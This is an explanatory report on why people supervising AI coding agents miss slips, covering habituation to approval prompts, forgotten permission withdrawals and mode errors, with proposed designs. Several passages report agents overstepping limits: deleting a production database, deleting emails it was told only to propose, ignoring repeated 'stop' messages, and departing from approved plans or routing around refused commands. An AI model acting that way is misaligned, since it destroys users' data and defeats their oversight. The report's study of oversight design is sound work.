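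*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so a system that requests approval for 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that requests approval for five. In its demonstration, safety was highest when the system referred only some of the actions to a person. Reviewers who labelled 125 actions reached only moderate agreement about which were risky, so some "missed" dangers may be differences of opinion.

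Practitioners report checking some requests more carefully than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. But 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. A third said they had become less careful over time.

A survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, fits this explanation less well. It found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools, which suggests some attention to risk. However, developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than others for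 six of the seven types, the opposite of what one would expect if developers were weighing the stakes.

General carelessness does not explain these approvals either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these figures are self-reported, and people cannot report a capture error they never noticed.

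Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background, which suggests that long runs of prompts are not the main problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another group first wrote rules saying whether the agent could spend money, delete things and so on, and then saw about 11 prompts on average. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants in that group had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

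This suggests that fatigue is not the whole explanation. It is not evidence against habit in long sessions, because 18 prompts is a short run. The groups also differed in more than the number of prompts. People who had just written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the danger.

Separating the three explanations would take data that Anthropic did not report.

| Evidence | If she approved out of habit | If she did not understand | If she was saving attention |
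|---|---|---|---|
| Where she looked before approving | Hardly at the command | At the command, long enough to read it | Briefly, but longer at anything that looked risky |
| What she says when told at once what she approved | "I didn't mean to" | "I didn't know it would do that" | "I don't read those here" |
| Whether she calls the same command dangerous when asked later | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect of a reward for each dangerous command caught | Some improvement | Little change | Large improvement |
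| Effect of moving the "approve" button | Improvement | Little change | Little change |

Someone who has seen 50 safe requests has a stronger habit of approving, but also a better reason to expect the next request to be safe. A longer run of harmless prompts therefore would not show whether people approve out of habit or to save effort on requests that are probably safe. The decline in Anthropic's study is consistent with both explanations.

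Most of these measurements are practical, since Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze, clicks, bodily signals and repeated self-reports in their study of coding agents. Until someone takes similar measurements of approvals, the most plausible conclusion is that most of Anthropic's testers did not read the dangerous command, because professionals would probably have recognised it if they had. How many slipped and how many chose not to read it is unknown.

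### How people stop noticing warnings

Repetition forms habits, and it also makes people respond less to what they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. The engineer's finger moves to "approve" out of habit, and habituation makes her less likely to notice the box. Researchers studied habituation to computer security warnings long before AI agents began asking for permission.

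Habituation starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall after that. In another brain-scan study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported that activity also declined for images of ordinary software, though less than for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

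Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran two longer experiments, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In the first, they tracked participants' brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during each session and partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent an overall decline. In the second, participants installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less.

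In both experiments, some participants saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, with a new symbol, a red background or movement. Their attention and caution declined less than those of participants whose warnings stayed the same. This supports habituation as the cause of the decline, since tiredness or a loss of interest in security should have affected both groups.

Vance and colleagues also review earlier experiments, including one in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. This is close to Anthropic's 13.6 percent, but the tasks were so different that the match is probably a coincidence. In a second experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

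Sunshine and colleagues (2009) observed people remember their answer to an earlier warning and repeat it for a new one, even when the risk had changed. In another experiment, people ignored warnings less often in risky situations when the buttons changed places at random. Both results suggest that people were repeating a practised response as well as paying less attention over time, although neither study measured habit directly.

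A brain scan measures how strongly people respond to an image, but not what they would decide about it. An approval request also differs from a standard warning because the command inside the box changes each time. The engineer could stop noticing the box and still notice an unusual command if she looked at it. The phone experiment is closest to her situation because its participants made real decisions about permissions on their own devices.

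### Why the last step is easy to forget

Someone who reads every request can still forget a step afterwards. This is a particular risk with temporary changes, because the person has to undo them after getting what they wanted. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, call forgetting such a step a post-completion error. Their example is leaving a bank card in the cash machine after taking the money.

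*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes a computer game used to study how people forget a final step. Players had to switch on a tracker, fire at an enemy ship until they destroyed it, and then switch the tracker off. Some also had to remember letters while they played. Players with a high memory capacity and no letters to remember forgot to switch the tracker off about 15 percent of the time. Players with a low capacity who also had to remember letters forgot about 75 percent of the time.

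Byrne and Bovair attribute the error to the limits of working memory, the small store of information that a person keeps active while doing a task. Once the ship is destroyed, the main goal is complete and no longer helps the player keep "switch off the tracker" in mind. If working memory is already full, the player can easily forget this last step, even though they still know the rule and would remember it if someone asked.

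Li and colleagues tested whether an interruption makes this worse. Students ran a simulated doughnut machine by entering settings in five compartments in a fixed order, starting the machine, reading a report and finally clicking a button to clean it. On some rounds, the screen switched to an arithmetic task for 75 seconds. The researchers analysed results from 31 students, excluding two who forgot to clean the machine every time and might never have learned the step.

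| Interruption | Rounds | Times students forgot to clean the machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 8 (8.6%) |
| Earlier in the task | 124 | 11 (8.9%) |
| Just before the cleaning step | 124 | 37 (29.8%) |

An interruption just before the last step more than tripled the error rate, but an earlier one made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues' explanation is that doing each step reminds a person of the next. A student interrupted early still had to finish the doughnuts, which provided the reminder to clean the machine. A student interrupted late had already had that reminder, and the screen was now prompting them to fetch the next order.

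In a second experiment, students had to clean the machine on only a third of the rounds, when a message at the start told them to. They forgot on about 27 percent of those rounds overall, compared with 16 percent in the first experiment. The two experiments used different students, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people forget a last step more easily when it is rarely needed.

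Students also sometimes entered settings without first selecting the right compartment, which Li and colleagues liken to typing into a window that is not selected. They made this error about as often with an interruption as without one. Fewer interruptions might therefore help the engineer remember her last step but do little to stop her from typing into agent B's window.

### What a few seconds can do

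Even a very short interruption can make people lose their place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested 300 students on a task with seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about characters on the screen. At U, for example, the student said whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether one was red or yellow. After L, the student returned to U. The word gave the order of the steps, so students were unlikely to forget the procedure.

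About every six steps, the task disappeared and the student had to type a few characters before continuing. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average, and typing two took 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step of the main task.

| Average interruption | Wrong step immediately after it | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

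The interruptions affected only the student's place in the sequence. Students who resumed at the correct step were as accurate on it as usual. They took 3.0 seconds to respond instead of 2.7 after the longer interruptions, and were no slower after the shorter ones. So a colleague watching the engineer return to her work could not rely on hesitation as a sign that she had lost her place.

Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step also activates the next, and that an interruption stops this by drawing attention elsewhere. Fading memory alone does not explain the errors, because the shorter interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step. After the longer interruptions, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one.

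The screen was deliberately designed not to show which step came next. In most earlier studies, by contrast, people resumed more slowly but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues think that richer displays in many of those studies may have let people work out where they had been. The size of the effect in the workplace will therefore depend heavily on what the screen shows.

### Temporary access that nobody withdraws

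Suppose agent B has to repair a damaged table in the production database. The engineer lets it change the database without asking her, intending to withdraw the permission after ten minutes. The agent finishes the repair, and she checks that the table is correct. A colleague then calls her to another problem. When she comes back, she sees the repaired table and starts on the next job without withdrawing the permission.

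Several conditions from the experiments were present at once. Her main goal was complete when she saw that the table was correct. The call came just before the last step, where an interruption did the most harm in the doughnut task. She also rarely has to withdraw access. If she was keeping track of agents A and C as well, her memory was probably under more load than usual. The analyst who left the power grid's monitoring tool switched off in 2003 was in a similar position, because he had good results and was about to go to lunch.

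Even a message from agent C that took her three seconds to dismiss might have had the same effect as the call, particularly if nothing on her screen showed that the extra access was still in place. The error rates from the experiments do not apply directly to her, since students playing a game have less reason to be careful than someone responsible for a production database. But an interruption roughly tripled the error rate in both the doughnut task and the longer version of the letter task, so the claim that interruptions increase errors is well supported.

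Her error was a lapse. If she had left the permission in place because she expected another repair in the afternoon, that would have been a decision, and perhaps a misjudgment.

The lapse does no damage by itself, and agent B may work for days without touching anything important. But the agent can now change the database without asking, so the next time the engineer tells it to tidy up the old tables, it can delete one she needs.

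## How supervisors notice a slip, and how much time they have

The GitLab engineer who emptied the folder on the wrong server noticed within a second or two, because his error produced something he could recognise as wrong. The engineer who forgot to tighten agent B's permissions may not notice for days, because her error changed nothing she was looking at.

### Comparing what happened with what was meant

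According to Norman, people detect a slip only if some part of the mind compares what they expected with what happened and the two differ. The comparison also has to take place at a level where the difference shows. For example, a driver on the way home turns the wheel by moving the right hand down and the left hand up. The mind can't check those movements directly against the intention "drive home", because that intention doesn't specify hand movements.

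Norman proposes that people have many monitors, each working at its own level. In speech, one might check loudness, another pronunciation, another the choice of word and another the meaning. An error can therefore pass one check and fail another. In his example, the driver of a van wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The puzzled passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated, "Adjust the window for me." This went on for several frustrating rounds. Norman suggests that the driver was monitoring whether the word came out properly, and "window" did.

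The engineer has the same problem if she types agent A's instruction into agent B's window and agent B reports, "Customer table emptied, no errors." She meant to empty a customer table, and the report doesn't specify which one was emptied, so it matches her intention. She would be much more likely to notice the slip if the report included the word "production" or a count of deleted rows that was a thousand times too large.

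Norman inferred these monitors from his collection of slips, and he did not always have a record of how people had caught them. Later laboratory work supports at least the fastest kind. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reviews experiments in which people had to respond quickly while researchers recorded their muscle activity. The muscle for the wrong response often began to contract, then stopped before it produced an error. These false starts were about ten times as common as completed errors. A supervisor may likewise start to move a finger towards "approve" and stop, without leaving any record.

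### Why omissions are harder to notice

A forgotten action is usually harder to notice than a wrong one because it leaves no visible change. The person has often stopped thinking about the intention too. Norman points out that if someone forgets both the action and the intention, little remains to alert that person or an onlooker.

Memory can also be falsely reassuring. According to research described by Blavier and colleagues, people sometimes believe they have done something they only planned, and one group of researchers suggested that this is more likely when they have planned it in detail. When people are unsure, they tend to check the result rather than search their memory. For example, they check whether the coffee has sugar in it instead of trying to remember adding it. The engineer could likewise check agent B's permission setting, but only if something made her wonder about it.

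*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer watched nine nurses give medication and recorded 93 errors, 37 percent of them omitted doses. The nurses noticed none of the 93. The researcher estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports. Some of the errors may have been mistakes rather than slips, since a nurse who misread an order would also have seen nothing wrong.

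Alexander's study used incident reports from pilots. Most described lapses or mistakes, and in most of those cases air traffic control had to step in. Pilots who caught their own lapses usually did so by chance, during a routine check of the aircraft's settings. Few reports described slips. Alexander thinks pilots corrected most slips before they became worth reporting. This is plausible, but the reports cannot confirm it because they omit any slips that pilots corrected and didn't report.

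### Sellen's diary study

The psychologist Abigail Sellen asked people to write down their everyday errors and how they discovered them. In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), she analysed nearly 600 slips, lapses and mistakes. Alexander gives percentages from Sellen's 1990 report on a diary study of 75 people, apparently the same study.

| How people noticed | Share of errors | How the engineer might notice |
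|---|---|---|
| The result was not what they expected | 39.5% | The customer website shows no customers |
| They remembered something they had not done (lapses) | 26.2% | On the train home, she thinks of agent B's permissions |
| Another person told them | 15.6% | A colleague asks why the table is empty |
| They noticed the action itself | 11.2% | She feels her finger hit the wrong key |
| Something physically stopped them | 7.6% | The database refuses the command |

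Sellen treated lapses separately because people usually discover them by being reminded rather than by seeing that an action has gone wrong. People noticed a little over half of the remaining errors from their results and only about 15 percent from the action itself, so they depend heavily on seeing what their actions lead to.

According to Blavier and colleagues' summary of Sellen, people notice an error from its visible result only if they had an expectation, are watching closely enough to see that it has failed, and connect the surprise to something they did. An engineer who sees an empty customer website might well blame the web server before suspecting their own actions. People can also catch familiar errors by looking for them, as many do in January because they know they tend to write last year's date.

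The diaries contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed. They show how people discover errors, but they can't show what share goes undiscovered.

### Are slips easier to notice than mistakes?

In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason calls mistakes "much harder to detect" than slips and lapses, because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have looked like. People may still argue about a mistake after someone has pointed it out. Slips are easier to detect because people can compare what they did with what they meant to do.

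Experiments give this some support. Alexander describes a 1984 study by Carl Martin Allwood in which 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They detected 87 percent of their errors in carrying out a method, which are close to slips, and 52 percent of their errors in choosing one. *Human Error Types*, an online guide, reports that people detect an average of 86 percent of their own skill-based errors, though it may draw on some of the same research.

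In a 1987 experiment by Antonio Rizzo and colleagues, sixteen people made 1,277 errors while using a database and detected 1,097 of them, or 86 percent. Alexander reproduces the percentage of errors they missed in each of two sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Slips and lapses missed | Rule-based mistakes missed | Knowledge-based mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied in complexity | 16% | 14% | 18% |
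| A new item to find in the same record each time | 5% | 6% | 32% |

In the first set of tasks, people were not much more likely to notice slips than other errors. Rizzo's explanation was that people working hard on a plan have little attention left for checking its execution. The types of error differed far more in how people noticed them than in how often. People recognized most slips suddenly, but they usually caught knowledge-based mistakes after becoming suspicious of a result.

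In a study that Blavier and colleagues cite, people who observed someone else's work noticed that person's mistakes more easily than their slips, which is the reverse of Reason's order. An observer can recognize a bad plan, but a well-executed slip may look sensible to anyone who does not know what the person intended.

### What delegation takes away

All of these figures come from people who did the work themselves. If the engineer had emptied the customer table by hand, she would have opened a connection to a database, looked up the table's name, perhaps counted the rows and then typed the deletion. At each step she might have seen a sign that she was in the wrong database.

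When she gives the job to agent B, she issues one command and the agent does the rest. It finds the table, works out which other tables depend on it, deletes everything in the right order and confirms that no rows remain. It does each step competently and as commanded. However, the command didn't match her intention, and the agent's checks don't cover that mismatch. A thorough agent could therefore make the work look more trustworthy without making the error any easier to see.

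Delegation also weakens most of the other ways people noticed slips in Sellen's diaries. The engineer can still notice what she types, but she types little. Obstacles help less, because an agent whose command is refused may look for another way to do what it was told. She can still notice a slip from the final result, but a customer may see it first. Wang and colleagues conclude from their 695 incidents that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between points of human involvement, and only partly on the model. Two supervisors who make the same slip with the same model could therefore have very different chances of catching it.

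### How many seconds there are

After the first visible sign of a slip, the supervisor still has to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. Two incidents from 2026 show how quickly an agent can do damage in the meantime. In both, the agent made the error, so they aren't evidence of how often supervisors slip.

In April an agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. The outage lasted 30 hours. In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took these figures from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so the developer's account is the only source for them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes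 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it came across links to folders elsewhere on the computer, treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live files.

If an agent does damage at a steady rate over *T* seconds, and the supervisor stops it *R* seconds after the damage starts, she prevents a fraction 1 − *R*/*T* of the damage, or none if *R* is longer than *T*.

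| Time until the agent stops | Saved from a nine-second deletion | Saved from a 103-second deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 78% | 98% |
| 16 seconds | Nothing | 84% |
| 1 minute | Nothing | 42% |
| 4 minutes | Nothing | Nothing |

The GitLab engineer needed about two seconds to notice his slip, and he was looking at the command he had just entered. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people whose only task was to decide on approval requests took a median of sixteen seconds when a request had only a short description. A supervisor who is reading agent C's output when agent B starts deleting would probably need longer than either.

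The formula also overestimates how much a supervisor can save by stopping the agent. The GitLab engineer stopped his deletion almost at once and still lost nearly everything in the folder. An agent can delete a whole database with a single request, so stopping it halfway through the nine seconds might save nothing. When damage happens this fast, the supervisor's ability to undo or delay the action matters much more than her alertness.

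### When "stop" does not stop the agent

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, noticed the problem in time but could not stop her agent remotely. In public posts in February 2026, she described connecting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email inbox and telling it to suggest emails to archive or delete, then wait for her approval. Instead, it started deleting them. She saw this on her phone and sent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to rush to the computer it was running on.

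Yue believed that the agent lost her instruction to wait when its software condensed a long conversation. Ying and colleagues later caused the same kind of loss on purpose. The deletion was therefore not the result of a slip by Yue, but if it had been, recognising the slip would have helped her just as little.

Yue's posts do not establish why her messages failed. The agent may not have read them until it had finished a series of steps, or it may have read them and not complied. A typed "stop" can be like a declared mode, which the agent is told about but not forced to follow, while shutting down the program is enforced. A supervisor who has only typed "stop" may not know how long a shutdown takes. In Yue's case, it included a run to another part of the house or office.

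### Finding an error in the agent's record

A supervisor who misses a slip as it happens can still read the record afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and lists its steps beside screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

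In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, though the browser showed that the agent had added two.

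The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. People recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so this comparison is only suggestive. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

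In the third study, the researchers compared the usual record with a new interface that included the requirements and assumptions and linked to the evidence for each.

| | Usual record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

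Judging by the published averages, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the usual record. The new interface may have saved some time, but it did not help people find more errors, and those who missed one felt more confident. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain. Participants also knew to look for errors and had a soft limit of five minutes per task, so they gave the records more attention than most records get.

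A slip by the supervisor might be even harder to find this way. The requirements come from the task as written, so if the engineer sends agent B the wrong instruction, that instruction becomes the requirement, and the interface could put a green check mark beside "customer table emptied". The list of assumptions might help her more, because an entry such as "used the production database" would show her what she had not intended.

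### When the agent asks

An agent might also catch the slip by asking before it acts. It can't see what the supervisor intended, so it can question only instructions that look odd without that knowledge. "Reset the test data" should look odd to agent B, which has no test data. But an agent told to "tidy up the old tables" would have no reason to ask, even if the engineer believes it is in a mode where it only makes proposals.

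The wording of the question also matters. The passenger in Norman's van asked what to do, and the driver repeated the wrong word. In another of his examples, someone said "badminton" when they meant table tennis. The listener asked "What?", and the speaker said "badminton" again. The speaker noticed the mistake only when the listener repeated the word as a question. If an agent asks "Do you want me to continue?", the engineer may well repeat her slip. If it asks "Do you want me to delete 80,000 customers from the production database?", she can compare that action with what she meant.

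Listeners sometimes correct a slip without mentioning it. Norman describes a person who objected to someone using the "hair comb" to cut threads, meaning the hair scissors. The other person understood and fetched a different pair, and neither mentioned the wrong word until a minute or two later. An agent that silently corrects instructions in this way is helpful when it guesses right, but a wrong guess replaces a correct instruction with one that nobody gave.

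No one seems to have published a count of how often agents question a supervisor's slip. The nearest evidence concerns instructions that leave something out. In the aquarium task, the price depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and the agent usually assumed that they did not. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants liked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably several at a time. The PocketOS agent wrote after the deletion that it should have asked first, which shows that a model can state the rule without having followed it.

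Researchers could measure this fairly simply by writing down what a supervisor intends, planting a slip in the instruction, and counting how often the agent asks before doing anything irreversible. They would also have to count its questions about correct instructions. Suppose one instruction in 500 contains a slip, and an agent questions 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 instructions, it would catch 18 of the 20 slips but also question about 499 correct instructions. Fewer than 4 percent of its questions would concern a slip, and a supervisor who had answered "yes" to the previous thirty questions might well answer "yes" to a question about a slip too.

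## Designs that reduce slips, and the evidence for them

A remedy has to fit the way the error arises. More questions from an agent would not help an engineer much if she answers "yes" to all of them, and a clearer mode display would not remind her to withdraw a permission. In 1983 Norman turned his classification of slips into rules for designing computer systems. The table applies five of these rules, taken from O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, to the engineer's agents.

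| Norman's rule | What it could mean for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Mode errors call for better feedback | The place where she types shows whether agent B will act or only propose |
| Description errors call for better system configuration | The test and production databases have names and windows that look nothing alike |
| Capture errors call for command sequences that don't overlap | Approving a deletion takes a different action from approving a list of files |
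| Fading intentions call for reminders | A notice about agent B's temporary access stays on the screen until the access ends |
| People will make errors anyway, so the system should tolerate them | She can restore a table after deleting it |

Norman also warned that inconsistency leads to errors. Claude Code's Shift+Tab is an example of inconsistency because it has two functions. Norman derived his rules from slips people had made, so they were informed guesses about how to prevent future ones. Other researchers later tested the rule about mode feedback in experiments.

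### Making modes fewer and harder to miss

The simplest way to prevent mode errors is to have fewer modes. In 1981 the computer scientist Larry Tesler argued for removing them altogether. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, doubted that this was possible. Even the Macintosh, which people called "modeless", renamed a file if the user typed while the file was selected. Programs also keep gaining functions, while the number of keys and mouse movements stays about the same.

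Some modes also protect people. Brewster's thesis on sound in computer interfaces gives the example of a system that lets users delete all their files in only one mode. If the mode is obvious, users are unlikely to delete the files by accident. Agent B's plan mode protects the engineer in a similar way. A team can still remove modes it doesn't need. Anthropic lets administrators set one starting mode for an organisation, or turn auto mode off.

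The modes that remain need cues that people notice while looking elsewhere. In 1986 the psychologist Andrew Monk tried sound as such a cue. As Brewster describes the experiment, participants played a game about running a chemical plant with five reactors. The oxygen in every reactor kept falling, and a player lost if any reactor ran out. To refill a reactor, the player typed its five-digit number in one mode, then switched to another mode and typed an amount of oxygen. Typing either number in the wrong mode was a mode error.

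In one experiment, every key press made a sound. One group heard the same tone throughout, while the other heard a high tone (2,200 hertz) when entering a reactor's number and a low tone (250 hertz) when adding oxygen. The group with two tones made a third fewer mode errors. Since both groups heard sounds, the improvement probably came from being able to hear which mode they were in, rather than from the noise keeping them alert.

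Monk's tone came only after a key press, so it could not prevent the first wrong keystroke. He thought it made players more aware of the modes in general. It might work better for the engineer, because she types a whole sentence before pressing Enter and could still delete it after hearing the tone. But she has three agents with up to six modes each, and six tones would be harder to tell apart than two.

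Sellen and colleagues compared a visual cue with a physical one, using twelve experts in the text editor vi and twelve people who had never used it. In vi, the same keys either enter text or move the cursor, depending on the mode. Participants had to insert a string of letters after each of 75 capitalised words. Every three to six seconds, a second computer beeped and showed them a digit to click on, which interrupted their editing much as a message from agent C interrupts the engineer's work with agent B.

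Each person did the task with all four combinations of two mode controls and two screens. They changed modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they entered text, and during text entry the screen either turned dark pink or stayed white. The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in errors and the screen for 4 to 5 percent. When experts used the pedal, the pink screen gave no further benefit. People also resumed editing sooner after an interruption when they had the pedal, while the screen colour made no detectable difference.

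The researchers acknowledge that the sizes of these effects depend on the cues they chose, and a flashing screen might have worked better. But a whole screen turning pink is far more conspicuous than most mode indicators, so the words "accept edits on" in a status bar would probably help less.

The researchers then tested why the pedal worked. Fifteen vi experts used the keys, the original pedal, which they held down to stay in a mode, and a pedal that they pressed once to enter a mode and again to leave it. They made the fewest errors with the original pedal. The press-once pedal was no better than the keys when the count excluded extra presses of Escape, which experts habitually make to be sure of the mode. Using a foot was therefore not enough to reduce errors. The continuous effort of holding the pedal down helped, probably because it let people feel which mode they were in. For the same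 reason, Sellen and colleagues expect more errors with Caps Lock than with Shift.

Held modes have drawbacks. In the second experiment, people pressed or released the held pedal a fraction of a second too early or too late 18 times, compared with twice for the press-once pedal. People also can't hold down a key for an hour while an agent works. Sellen and colleagues recommend held modes for short, frequent departures from a main task. For instance, the engineer's software could treat every instruction as a request for a proposal unless she held a key while sending it. Nobody seems to have tested such a key with AI agents.

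### Approvals that lapse when the state changes

To save the 4,000 orders that arrived in "orders_import" while she was in a meeting, the engineer needed an approval that was valid only for the table as she had seen it. A clearer mode display would not have saved them. Software can provide such an approval by tying it to a version number that goes up with every change to the table.

| Time | Event | Table's version |
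|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent B asks to delete the table, and the software attaches the version number to the request | 118 |
| 10:01 | The engineer sees that the table is empty, then leaves for a meeting | 118 |
| 10:20 | Another program loads 4,000 orders | 119 |
| 10:31 | She approves the deletion of version 118 | 119 |
| 10:31 | The software compares the numbers, cancels the approval and shows her a new request that mentions 4,000 orders | 119 |

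The comparison and the deletion have to happen as one operation, during which no other program can change the table. Otherwise, orders could arrive between the two.

This design would be very annoying on a busy table. If the table changes every 30 seconds on average and the engineer takes 30 seconds to answer, about 63 percent of her approvals will lapse, by the formula for outdated state, though most of the changes may not matter to her decision. A narrower condition, such as "delete this table only if it is still empty", avoids most of the needless refusals, but someone has to work out beforehand which changes matter.

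The version number also records the state when the agent made its request, which may differ from the state the supervisor has in mind. If Alexey Grigorev approved `terraform destroy` after the agent had swapped the state file, a version check would have passed. He would have had a better chance of catching the mistake if the request had named the systems that would be destroyed.

An automated reviewer can also work from outdated information. In Claude Code, some commands discard changes that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. Anthropic now gives its automated reviewer the current list of these changes before such a command runs.

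### Naming the target

GitLab's two server names differed in a single character. Names such as "live-customers" and "practice-data" have little in common, so a loose description of one would be less likely to fit the other. Different colours or window positions could also help, though people may stop noticing a colour that never changes.

Software can also require a supervisor to type the target's name before a dangerous command runs. In the hospital trial of identity checks, typing the patient's details prevented more errors than clicking to confirm them. But if both databases contain a table called "customers", the engineer can type "customers" correctly and still empty the wrong table. The software should ask for the part that differs, such as "live" or "practice".

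The confirmation box should also ask for the target's name before displaying it. If "live" already appears above the box, a supervisor can copy it without recalling which database she meant. Asking "Which database do you want to empty?" first makes her recall what she intended. If she types "practice" in agent B's window, the software can detect that her answer doesn't match the agent's target. The agent must not be able to fill in the answer for her, because it would supply the name of the target it had already chosen.

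Typed confirmation suits only a few commands that are hard to reverse, because typing takes time and people who type the same word fifty times a day will do it automatically.

### Asking less often

A confirmation box often fails to stop a habitual action because the answer is nearly always the same. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives the example of someone who closes a document after editing it for an hour. When a box asks whether to close it without saving, they click "Yes" without thinking, because confirming has become part of the habit of closing documents.

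Designers could apply Norman's rule about overlapping sequences by requiring different actions for dangerous approvals than for ordinary ones. If the engineer approves ordinary requests with Enter but has to open a deletion request and choose from a list, pressing Enter out of habit won't delete anything. This works only while deletions are rare, because the longer sequence can also become a habit if she uses it often.

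Designers can also remove harmless approval requests, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. The supervisor then doesn't need to approve each step. According to Anthropic, sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Agent A could do nearly all its work in a sandbox, but Agent B could not, because its job is to change the production database.

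Yan's experiment with user-written rules showed that fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. The remaining requests have to be worth reading and contain the facts that a decision depends on.

A supervisor who approves a whole plan sees related actions together. An engineer who reads "copy the customer table, change the copy, delete the original" can ask whether anyone has checked the copy. A request that mentioned only the deletion would give her little reason to ask. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach after the work, in which an agent finishes a logical unit and presents all its changes together for review. This suits work that the engineer can still reverse.

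Claude Code's users do seem to read plans, but an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If agent B hits an error halfway through and takes steps outside the plan, the engineer has not approved those steps. Software could enforce the plan by allowing only the listed actions and requiring new approval for anything else. Without such enforcement, the agent can depart from an approved plan, much as it can from a declared mode.

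### Permissions that end by themselves

Reminders help people who forget a last step, but a better design removes the step. When the engineer lets agent B change the production database for a ten-minute repair, the software could withdraw the permission after fifteen minutes, so she would not have to remember to do it.

Suppose she grants the permission at five o'clock on Friday afternoon and forgets it until nine on Monday. Without an expiry time, agent B has access for 64 hours, almost all of it unnecessary. With a limit of fifteen minutes, the unnecessary access lasts about five minutes. The permission could instead end when the repair does. Nobody would have to guess how long the repair will take, but the software would need a reliable way to detect that the agent had finished.

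Permissions should expire by default, but prohibitions should last until someone removes them. When either one expires, the agent's mode changes without anyone commanding it at that moment, and such changes surprised many pilots. If a permission expires and an engineer has lost track, the agent starts asking again and she gets a question she didn't expect. If a prohibition expires, the agent starts acting without asking and may delete something she didn't expect it to.

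The software also has to avoid stopping a repair halfway, because a partial repair could leave the table worse than before. It could let the agent finish the current operation but start no new ones. A box offering to extend the permission would protect less than it appears to, because she could approve it out of habit.

### Undo and delay

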